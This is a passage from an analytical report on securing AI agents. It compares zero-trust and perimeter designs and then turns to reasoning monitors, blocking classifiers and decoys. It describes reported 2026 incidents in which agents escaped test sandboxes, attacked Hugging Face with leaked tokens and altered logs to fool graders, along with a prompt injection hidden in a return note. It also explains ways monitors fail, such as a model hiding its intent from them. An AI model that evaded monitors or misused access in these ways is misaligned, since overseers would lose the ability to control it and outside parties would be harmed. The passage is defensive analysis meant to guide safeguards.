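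*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes the Access Proxy that Google built to apply these rules. The proxy became the only way for employees to reach internal web services, so every such service had to move behind it. It identifies the user and the device, consults a central access engine and logs the request. It removes the user's credential before forwarding the request, so the service can't reuse that credential. The service can make finer decisions, such as whether the user may change a particular record.

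Some outside software didn't fit this model because it was designed for a direct connection, so Google had to build special tunnels for it. A machine fetching a security update might have no user to identify, so the proxy could skip that part of the check. OpenAI's package proxy shows how much an arrangement for routine downloads can matter once agents use it.

### One request under NIST's design

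The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave zero trust its standard definition in 2020. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already present and to trust their own network no more than anyone else's. It divides each check between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision.

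Suppose an accountant working at home opens the company's payroll records.

1. The request reaches an enforcement point in front of the payroll system, which holds it until there is a decision.
2. The decision point assesses how confident it can be of the accountant's identity for this request, whether the laptop is in good order, and how sensitive the records are. It may also consider the time and the accountant's location.
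3. It compares the result with the company's policy. The policy might let accountants read payroll records on an up-to-date company laptop but not on a personal phone.
4. If the request meets the policy, the enforcement point opens a protected session between the laptop and the payroll system.
5. The assessment continues during the session, as NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) explains. If the laptop develops a problem, the company can withdraw the access.
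6. If the accountant then asks for a personnel file, the decision starts again. Having logged in to payroll isn't enough.

The checks stop at the enforcement point, and NIST calls the area behind it the implicit trust zone. If the payroll and personnel systems share a zone, an intruder who gets into one may reach the other without another check. NIST therefore wants these zones to be as small as possible. Google's finer checks inside each service have the same purpose.

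### The federal mandate and the surviving perimeter

In January 2022 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt zero trust. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) set goals for the end of September 2024. Agencies had to adopt logins that resist phishing, keep a complete inventory of their devices, encrypt web traffic inside their own networks, and treat every application as if people could reach it from the internet.

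The order required less on perimeters, where agencies only had to "begin executing a plan to break down their perimeters into isolated environments" by the deadline. Even if the plan fully succeeded, they would have many small perimeters instead of a few large ones.

NIST had also predicted that most organisations would keep some perimeter security alongside zero trust while they modernised. It credited federal firewalls with helping to block attackers from the internet, but said they were less effective against attackers already inside and couldn't protect remote workers or cloud services. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on its final practice guide, which describes example systems that organisations can choose to copy. The deadline and the examples are evidence of what officials wanted, but they don't show how many organisations finished the work.

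AI developers still use perimeters. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on a network boundary to contain their riskiest tests. After the boundaries failed, both companies strengthened them and added monitoring. Unlike AT&T's gateway, these boundaries have to keep an agent in as well as keep attackers out.

### More checkpoints and one set of rules

The first proposed zero trust architecture still had a large checkpoint in the middle. In *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, Kindervag (2010) proposed a "segmentation gateway" that would combine the functions of a firewall, an intrusion prevention system and several other products. It would connect all the segments of the network, so traffic between them would have to cross it, and administrators would manage everything from one console. Kindervag presented this as a theoretical design, and some of its parts didn't exist yet.

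Later designs spread the enforcement out more but kept the rules together.

| Design | Who or what sets the rules | Where enforcement happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T's gateway | The gateway's administrators | At the gateway |
| Bellovin's distributed firewall | A central administrator | On every machine |
| Kindervag's segmentation gateway | A central management system | Between segments of the network |
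| Google's BeyondCorp | A security team, with service owners adding their own rules | At the Access Proxy, with finer checks in each service |
| NIST's architecture | The organisation's policy, applied by a decision point | At enforcement points in front of resources |

A distributed firewall removes the single chokepoint for traffic, as Bellovin argued, but whoever controls the software that delivers the policy can change the rules on every machine. The Jericho Forum foresaw this kind of danger and wanted permissions and keys to come under independent control, because otherwise there would always be "a weakest link at the top of the chain of trust." NIST's list of threats to zero trust begins with subversion of the decision process.

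Central rules also help in an emergency. When somebody found a flaw in browser plugins, Google wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated browser to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes. A mistaken or malicious rule could presumably spread almost as quickly, so it matters that Google tests changes to the proxy's configuration and tries them on a small scale first. Google also keeps local copies of the data the proxy needs, and a way to repair the proxy that doesn't depend on it.

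The quality of that data is another shared weakness. Tishbi and colleagues warn that unreliable information about employees or devices leads to wrong access decisions. Adding more enforcement points won't help if they all act on the same wrong information.

Agents make the central service harder to protect because they may help maintain it. Google lets the owners of each service edit their own part of the proxy's configuration. At a company that works this way, a coding agent that helps a service's owners could write the rules that govern its own access. The company would need someone outside the agent's control to approve such changes, and would have to deny the agent access to the credentials used to publish them.

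### What carries over to agents

The strongest part of the analogy is that work bypasses the checkpoint. As employees took their laptops home and companies moved services to the cloud, less and less of the work passed through the firewall. Agents' scripts, background programs and commits bypass a checkpoint in much the same way. Bellovin proposed moving enforcement to where work happens, which makes sense for both networks and agents.

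The problem of unknown connections also applies to AI agents. AT&T's unguarded second link and the open connection in Anthropic's tests 38 years later were nearly the same mistake. AT&T escaped harm because a worm happened not to reach the link in time. Anthropic's agents were already inside the environment, where they had time to look around and a task that gave them a reason to.

The history also supports the view that traffic shouldn't be trusted just because it comes from inside the network. OpenAI's outbound controls trusted whatever came from the package proxy, which is the kind of trust BeyondCorp set out to remove. But a decision point like the one NIST describes would also have had trouble, because it couldn't have distinguished agents that shared a credential.

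People work around firewalls much as some agents work around refusals. Ioannidis and colleagues write that users can almost always get past a firewall, and tend to do it in the least secure way, such as by giving away a password. They concluded that a system should offer people some legitimate flexibility. Their prototype let users pass their access on to others, but never more access than they had themselves. The equivalent for agents is to give them an approved way to do necessary work, or to report that a task is impossible, before blocking the unapproved ways.

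### Where the comparison breaks down

Zero trust is mainly a defence against people who shouldn't have access. An agent often should have access but may misuse it, either because an attacker has tricked it into using its authority on their behalf (the "confused deputy" problem) or because it pursues its task too single-mindedly. In the accountant's example, an agent could pass every check and then change the wrong salary.

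Human insiders pose the same problem, and zero trust never fully solved it. Kindervag also cites the case of Cynthia Whitehead, whose job gave her access to payroll. Over three years, she listed more than a dozen former employees as working again and collected about $300,000 in their pay. Tighter permissions might have limited the fraud, but somebody had to have access to payroll, so the remaining safeguards were inspection and deterrence. Whitehead was sentenced to just over five years in prison, and the prospect of such a sentence restrains most people with payroll access. Nobody has shown that a comparable threat restrains an AI agent, so oversight of agents must rely more on inspection.

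Speed makes inspection harder when a company allows an agent's actions and relies on noticing problems later. Kindervag described modern attackers as patient, collecting information over weeks, months or years. But even if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had spread their roughly 17,600 actions evenly over three full days, they would have carried out about 120 every half hour. Google needed that long to put its emergency browser rule into effect. A check that holds each request until a decision is made avoids this problem because the agent has to wait.

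The third difference, which favours perimeters, is that Google had to accommodate thousands of existing devices, programs and working habits, whereas an agent's operator can often build a fresh sandbox for each task and delete it afterwards. Several of Bellovin's pressures are then weaker. Nobody takes the sandbox home, the operator can arrange to decrypt its traffic, and the measurements of Kairos showed that checking adds little delay. A perimeter too strict for an office may therefore be practical for an agent.

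That advantage shrinks when the agent works on a developer's laptop, among the developer's files and saved logins. It also depends on what the operator rebuilds. OpenAI's rebuilt package proxy was still shared by design, and agents soon got through it again.

The last difference is who is harmed. Zero trust grew out of companies' efforts to protect their own systems, and Bellovin's sample policy ends with a rule that allows every outgoing connection from an inside machine. In 2026, most of the serious harm fell on outsiders, whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic had no authority to guard. A company can require a check in front of each of its own services, but it can't install one at Hugging Face or on a stranger's website. Some of those services may not check who is making a request. The Philadelphia police page accepted tips from the public, so Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't need a stolen credential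 or a privileged network to submit a false tip.

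## The case for checking every request where it arrives

A payroll system or a payment service, unlike the Philadelphia police page, can refuse any request that lacks proof of who is asking and what they may do. People who want zero trust for agents would put the main check at the service that holds the data or performs the action.

The best argument for checking requests where they arrive is that every refund has to go through the refund service, whether the agent calls a hosted tool, runs a script or clicks through a website. The company only has to list its own valuable services, which is a shorter list than everything the agent could do on a computer, and it doesn't have to rely on the agent's harness.

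The service also has better information about an action's purpose than a monitor beneath the agent. A refund service receives a request for a refund and has records of the order, the price and any earlier refunds. It can refuse to refund the same kettle twice even if nobody anticipated that an agent would try.

The receiving service's log is also harder for an agent to falsify. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered the records of their own tool calls. A refund service, by contrast, keeps its own record of what it paid, regardless of what the agent's machine reports. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which was the target of the intrusion, was the first to detect it.

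### An identity and a narrow permission

Suppose an online shop uses agents to handle returns. Customer 4471 has sent back a $60 kettle, and the shop starts an agent to deal with it.

The agent first needs an identity of its own. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued for giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them, because shared credentials leave nobody clearly accountable. Each running agent should have a separate identity, so that the shop can tell the agent handling the kettle from the hundred handling other returns. An agent's own claim isn't enough to establish its identity. Under SPIFFE, an existing framework for identifying software, the platform that runs a program can verify which program it is and then issue it a cryptographic identity.

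This identity doesn't yet allow the agent to pay anyone. Its software must first request a token from the shop's authorisation server. A token is a short signed message that sets out what its holder may do. This one permits payments to customer 4471, up to $100 in total, through the refund service only, for the next 15 minutes. The limit is higher than the kettle's price because the agent may add postage or a small goodwill payment. Many tokens carry only a broad permission such as "issue refunds", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request details like these. The server has to set the limit from the shop's own record of the return, because the limit wouldn't restrain the agent if the server granted whatever it requested.

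The agent then requests a $60 refund. The service checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended service, and compares the request with the limits and the order. It repeats these checks for the next request, even if that arrives a second later. Since $100 is a total, the service also has to keep a running sum, and check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, if a $60 refund and a $50 goodwill payment arrive together, the service could check each against the full $100 and pay out $110.

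The service logs every request under the agent's identity, including those it refuses. The refusals are worth reading because an agent that asks for $400, then $200, then $99 is probably looking for the limit.

If the shop becomes suspicious, it can revoke the token, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. Agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face could do a lot of damage in 15 minutes. For payments, the service should also check a list of revoked tokens each time. This adds a small delay, and when the list is unavailable, the shop has to either stop refunds or pay them without the check.

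### The same refund by three routes

Suppose customer 4471 also owns a $400 television from the shop and doesn't intend to return it. The customer hides an instruction in the return note telling the agent to refund the television as well. The agent follows the instruction and becomes a confused deputy. The refund service records the television's price but not what is in the warehouse, so the order alone gives it no reason to refuse.

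| How the request arrives | Credential it carries | $60 for the kettle | $400 for the television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the tool gateway | The agent's token | Paid | Refused |
| From a script the agent wrote | The agent's token | Paid | Refused |
| From a script, with an old key found in a settings file | A general key with no limits | Paid | Paid |
| Through a browser, with the agent's own login | A session with the token's limits | Paid | Refused |
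| Through a browser where an employee is logged in | The employee's session | Paid, in the employee's name | Paid, if the employee may refund that much |

The result of the check depends on the credential and is the same whatever route the request takes, as expected from the argument for zero trust. With the check at the service, the shop no longer has to list the agent's paths, but it does have to list every credential the service accepts. It also has to close any other way in. If the agent can write directly to the database from which the service takes its payments, the service's check never runs.

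That is still a worthwhile trade, because a service's owner can refuse old keys without knowing where the copies are. But it takes work that many companies have put off. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files, documents and logs. It warns that even an agent with strict limits may find an abandoned credential and use it.

The employee's browser session undermines the log as well as the limit. Reporting on comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, Kotz writes that organisations need a "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution".

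 If the log names only the employee, an investigator will start by questioning the wrong party.

A refund agent suits this design unusually well because its job is narrow. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test may need access to one file or fifty, and nobody can tell in advance which. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable". An agent given too little privilege may be unable to do its job, as happened with AgentBouncer's strictest setting, which blocked most ordinary work.

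### What governments have published and what companies can use

National cyber agencies have endorsed the general design. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the agencies recommend a distinct identity for every agent, narrow privileges, strong authentication and continuous verification. They also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). This advice is a good reason to cap the refund at $100, whichever technology the shop uses.

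NIST is further from a finished product. The February paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft proposal for a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents, using commercial products in NIST's laboratories. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November, reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. In late October, Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series that began in August. NIST intends the project to end with a practice guide containing example systems and lessons from building them. The guide would help companies copy the design, but unlike the tests of Kairos and AgentBouncer, it wouldn't measure how many attacks the design stops.

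Two other official documents are finished. On September 15, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It deals with incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Its remedies include monitoring for unexpected activity, protecting the monitors and shutting agents down, so the three agencies evidently don't expect access checks to be enough.

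Companies can already use most of the parts in the refund example. NIST counts SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, the main standard for authorisation tokens, among the existing foundations, and MCP already uses OAuth to authorise agents. Several useful additions are at an earlier stage. One of these, Transaction Tokens, would carry a request's limits with it from service to service.

Companies may not be using them for agents, though. NIST says people commonly give agents their own personal or work credentials, and that even among organisations that have adopted zero trust, not all grant access only when somebody needs it. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March that people and agents expect finer control than current identity systems can give. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies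 for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Borrowed and stolen credentials

A shop can give its own agents separate identities, but it can't do this for its customers' agents. If a customer gives an agent a password, the shop's website receives an ordinary login. NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to their users. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first project. That is an understandable way to start, but the outsiders whom agents may harm need to recognise agents that belong to somebody else.

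A good login for agents won't help if people ignore it, and NIST thinks they will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one. An agent might also ask the user for a password. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent's tools request more information from the user mid-task, and NIST warns that somebody could use it to collect credentials. MCP's documentation advises against using it for sensitive information.

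A service that can't identify agents can still limit what any caller may do. For example, a bank that holds the first payment to a new recipient for a day gives the customer time to object, whether an agent or a thief sent it or the customer sent it by mistake. The drawback is that honest customers also have to wait.

Stolen credentials are another problem, because most tokens work for anyone who holds them. Under a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one to itself. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key, and the software signs each request with the private key. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce a matching signature, so the service refuses the request.

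A thief who can read the token may be able to read the private key too, if both are ordinary files. The operator can prevent that by keeping the key in a security chip that signs requests but never releases it. This binds the credential to one machine. It would have made some of the credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion much less useful, since the agents found them online and used them from elsewhere. It doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential on the machine where it belongs, because the chip signs that agent's requests like any others.

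The agents also got into Hugging Face through flaws in its systems, which credential checks don't protect against. A service can enforce its rules only if its own software is sound. Bellovin kept the firewall for this reason, and the owner of a refund service has the same reason to keep most of the internet, and most agents, from connecting to it.

### Permitted requests that add up

A request can come from the right agent, with a valid token, for a permitted amount, and still be part of a theft. In *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026), a sponsored interview in Help Net Security, Chris Webber of the security company Teleport says that actions can be "individually authorized" and "collectively destructive", and he wants limits on groups of agents as well as on single ones. Teleport sells products for this, but Webber is right that permitted amounts can add up to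 a harmful total.

Suppose the shop handles 300 returns a day and genuine payments average $40, or $12,000 in all. With a limit of $100 per return, the agents could pay out $30,000, so a fraud that affected all the agents could take up to $18,000 a day without breaking a rule. A daily cap of $15,000 across all the agents would reduce that to $3,000. But after a holiday the shop may have 400 genuine returns, totaling $16,000, and the last customers would have to wait until somebody raised the cap. A lower cap would reduce the possible loss further but delay genuine refunds more often.

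A system can require a person to approve anything above the cap. NIST warns against relying on this too heavily, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login prompts until they accept one. Approval works best when the cap is loose enough that approval requests are rare.

Totals don't help when the danger lies in the order of events. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends something outside the company. Each step may be permitted on its own, and many existing policy engines ignore earlier requests when deciding a new one. The paper proposes a decision point that keeps a record of the whole session, so a confidential read in the morning can rule out an outside message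 in the afternoon.

This remedy makes the services less independent of one another. The mail service has no record of what the agent read in the customer database, so both services would have to report to a shared history and consult it. If one service doesn't report, the history has a gap, and an attacker who controls the history can mislead every service that relies on it. The arrangement is still more robust than a single gateway, because a refund service that loses access to the shared history can still enforce its own $100 limit. How well it would work in practice is unknown. In tests, the core of the proposed system took only millionths of a second per decision, but the paper leaves a trial of the full system against live agents to future work.

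### Effects that reach no service

An agent can do harm without sending a request to any service. On a developer's laptop, it can delete a folder of photographs or overwrite a week of unsaved work. The operating system checks whether the agent's account may change those files, but if the agent runs under the developer's account, the check allows the changes. NIST advises against giving local agents their users' accounts and recommends a sandbox or a hardened harness, which in effect adds a checkpoint on the machine.

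A company can also keep a protected copy of its work somewhere other than the developer's laptop. If the code is on a server that doesn't allow its history to be erased, an agent that wrecks the local folder destroys only the work done since the last upload. Backups protect documents in the same way, provided that the agent has no credential for deleting the backups. Neither measure protects a secret that the agent has already read, or stops a program it has left running on the laptop under the developer's account.

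## The case for watching the agent's reasoning and its machine

Watching an agent's reasoning and its machine can reveal what watching its traffic alone would miss. If an agent leaves a program running on a developer's laptop, a sensor there can record that the program started, even if the program never contacts a service. If the agent also wrote down why it wanted the program, an overseer reading along could have learned of the plan before the program existed.

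The main advantage of watching an agent's written reasoning is that it often states a purpose that reviewers at other checkpoints have to guess. On May 12, 2026, before an OpenAI agent left the first note on the company's package proxy, it wrote that it could communicate by uploading one, though it doubted this would work. In July, another agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Both passages appear in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first note passed as ordinary use of the proxy's storage, but the July sentence would alarm even a reader without security training.

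Some of the agents tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to fool the automatic grader, and OpenAI reports that they were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their reasoning. An overseer who read their reasoning wouldn't have had to infer the deception from the tool calls.

### The parts of such a system

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early test on coding agents that cheated at their tasks. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. It also found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, which is encouraging because an overseer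 may not have a trustworthy monitor as capable as the agent.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring an agent's reasoning works. Current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of how they are designed, and they struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. A complicated intrusion should therefore leave more evidence in the reasoning than a simple harmful act, such as deleting a folder.

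An overseer can also review transcripts afterwards, which is called offline monitoring. This gives the overseer time to read carefully and compare many runs, but it can't prevent the actions it finds. A blocking classifier examines a proposed tool call before the harness runs it, and can refuse it. The one Anthropic built after its incidents checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

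Host sensors record events on the machine, such as a program starting or gaining extra privileges. They cover scripts and background programs that no tool call describes. Unlike Kairos, a sensor usually reports an action without holding it back. OpenAI is adding host sensors across its research machines, along with a common minimum level of monitoring for accounts, networks and the systems that manage them.

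OpenAI is also adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires". A decoy might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use it is suspicious, even if the request otherwise looks normal, so decoys should produce few false alarms. But they detect only agents that happen to touch them.

Decoys are useful in testing too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In a later note in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

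### Seeing, judging and stopping

On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' activity but misjudged it and let the test continue, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

Each of these stages takes time, and the methods differ in where the delay falls.

| Method | Seeing | Judging | Stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's blocking classifier | Before the tool call runs | At once, by software | Before the tool call runs |
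| OpenAI's new reasoning monitor | While the model is writing | An alert within 30 minutes, then up to 30 minutes for staff | When staff pause the work |
| Host sensor or decoy | When the event occurs | When a person or program assesses the alert | After that assessment |
| Anthropic's transcript reviews of 2026 | Recorded at the time | About three to seven months later | Too late |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the second row. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool calls and the order of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work if they can't establish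 conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The first 30 minutes are a target, and they start when the monitoring system detects the activity, which may be some time after it began. Agents can also do a lot in an hour, about 240 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents in that intrusion posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from one of its machines. An alert that met the target could still have arrived after the credentials had spread.

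Even so, an hour would have been much better than the roughly three days the intrusion lasted. The two approaches suit different harms. If an action can't be undone, such as sending out a password, something has to block it in advance. If the harm builds up over many steps, a quick alert can prevent most of it.

The rule about unresolved alarms may matter more than the time limit. It would have allowed the June 27 responders to let the test continue only if they had shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and it wants severe cases to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

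### Which work the laboratories monitor

No monitor read the agents' reasoning as they produced it in OpenAI's July tests. OpenAI had monitored many of its main training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. It had focused monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out the tests in which it had deliberately removed other safeguards.

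OpenAI now requires reasoning monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says similar monitoring covers all tool use by outside customers' Astra agents. These rules still leave out some agents, such as those running on weaker models, though OpenAI's stated goal is to cover all work in which a model has tools.

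OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't say what share of its total computing it now monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring adds overall or how much remains unmonitored.

Anthropic had a similar gap. It reviewed the work of its internal coding agents and monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all," the company wrote in August.

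The blog rud.is (2026), discussing Anthropic's August risk report, notes that the cybersecurity incidents all fell in an area where Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the activity. If Anthropic had picked transcripts at random at that rate, the chance of including at least one of the six runs it disclosed in July would have been about 1.2%, so even a perfect reviewer would almost certainly have missed all six.

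Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and added its blocking classifier to its own evaluations and many of its training environments. It asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to monitor those models' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that leaves its permitted scope. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

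Accidental gaps in monitoring can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Those classifiers serve a different purpose, but any monitor that somebody has to connect to each new kind of work can have the same gap. A company therefore needs a list of everywhere its agents run, drawn from a source other than the monitor's own logs.

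### Running the monitors on the 2026 incidents

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a judgement in hindsight, and OpenAI used what it learned while investigating the incident to improve the monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour. It doesn't say how much that work contributed to the deployed version, or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same period.

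The claim is still plausible because the agents' reasoning was blatant. But it covers only the alert, not what the staff would have done next. A day is plenty of time to stop a test if the person who receives the alert understands it.

Anthropic published more detailed results on September 9, from running several monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful software package. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

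| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers against hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto Mode's check on each action | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |
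| Offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking classifier reliably catches this behaviour, but it built that classifier in response to these incidents. Its older classifiers against hacking did well, partly because the instructions described a hacking exercise, which triggered them. They would block legitimate hacking tests for the same reason, so Anthropic doesn't use them in those tests.

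Claude Code's Auto Mode lets the agent continue after a refusal and asks the user what to do only after three refusals in a row. If refusals were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have about a 29% chance of all being refused, so Auto Mode would soon ask the user. For the internal research model, the chance would be about 1 in 2,900. Anthropic thinks Auto Mode would probably have stopped the other two attacks but would not reliably have stopped this one, perhaps because the run looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

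The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half the actions. With the internal research model, however, the monitor found nothing wrong in the actions and raised an alert only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

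These results support reading each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raising an alarm if it looks bad either time. That would have caught all three incidents. But two readings cost more than one and produce more false alarms.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning, but the reasoning was a poor guide to what it would do. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

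Models can also do simple work without writing any reasoning, and the reasoning they do write may not be the real cause of their actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, accepts that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but recommends it as one safeguard among several.

Training can make the reasoning less informative. Suppose an agent with an impossible task gets 0 points for admitting defeat and 1 point for cheating successfully. To discourage cheating, the developer deducts 2 points whenever a monitor finds it in the reasoning. A cheat that the agent writes about now scores −1, but one that it doesn't write about still scores 1. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so the agent may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

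OpenAI's 2025 experiments found this effect. Penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. *CoT Monitoring* adds that a small amount of such training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. That makes the training tempting, but with more of it, models may learn to hide their intent.

Both companies therefore try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that training creates no direct incentive to hide bad aims in reasoning that nobody supervises. The rule is hard to keep. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that errors in its set-up had led a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar accident, and Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly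 agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects.

Blocking an action during training raises the same problem, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor stops it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to reduce that incentive.

Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning is diminishing anyway. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to in tests. In other tests, Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol, so the company may have a better-behaved model that is harder to check. The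 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes an OpenAI researcher as "deeply worried by the trend".

### False alarms and privacy

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent sessions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 109 alarms a day, and only nine would be real. If each alarm took 30 minutes to review, the company would need about 55 hours of staff time a day.

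Companies reduce this burden by checking in stages, as OpenAI's monitor does. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, a simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, which Claude then read. The first stage has to select broadly, because the second stage covers only what the first passes on.

People can also become too ready to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can prove the alarm false guards against this, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI warns customers that its monitoring of Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. Users of ChatGPT and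 OpenAI's coding product, Codex, may be able to review the action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people it works for. Its transcript may contain customer contracts, employee messages or patient records that the agent has read. A sensor on a developer's laptop may also record the developer's own programs. A company can limit the intrusion by running the agent in a separate container and placing sensors only there, and by letting staff open a transcript only after an automated reader has flagged it.

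Deleting records early would protect privacy further, but some incidents are discovered late. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened in January. Deleting transcripts after 90 days would have erased the evidence. The company could keep a smaller record for longer, such as a list of the network addresses the agent contacted, which might show that something happened without preserving everything the agent read.

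### Agents whose reasoning is out of reach

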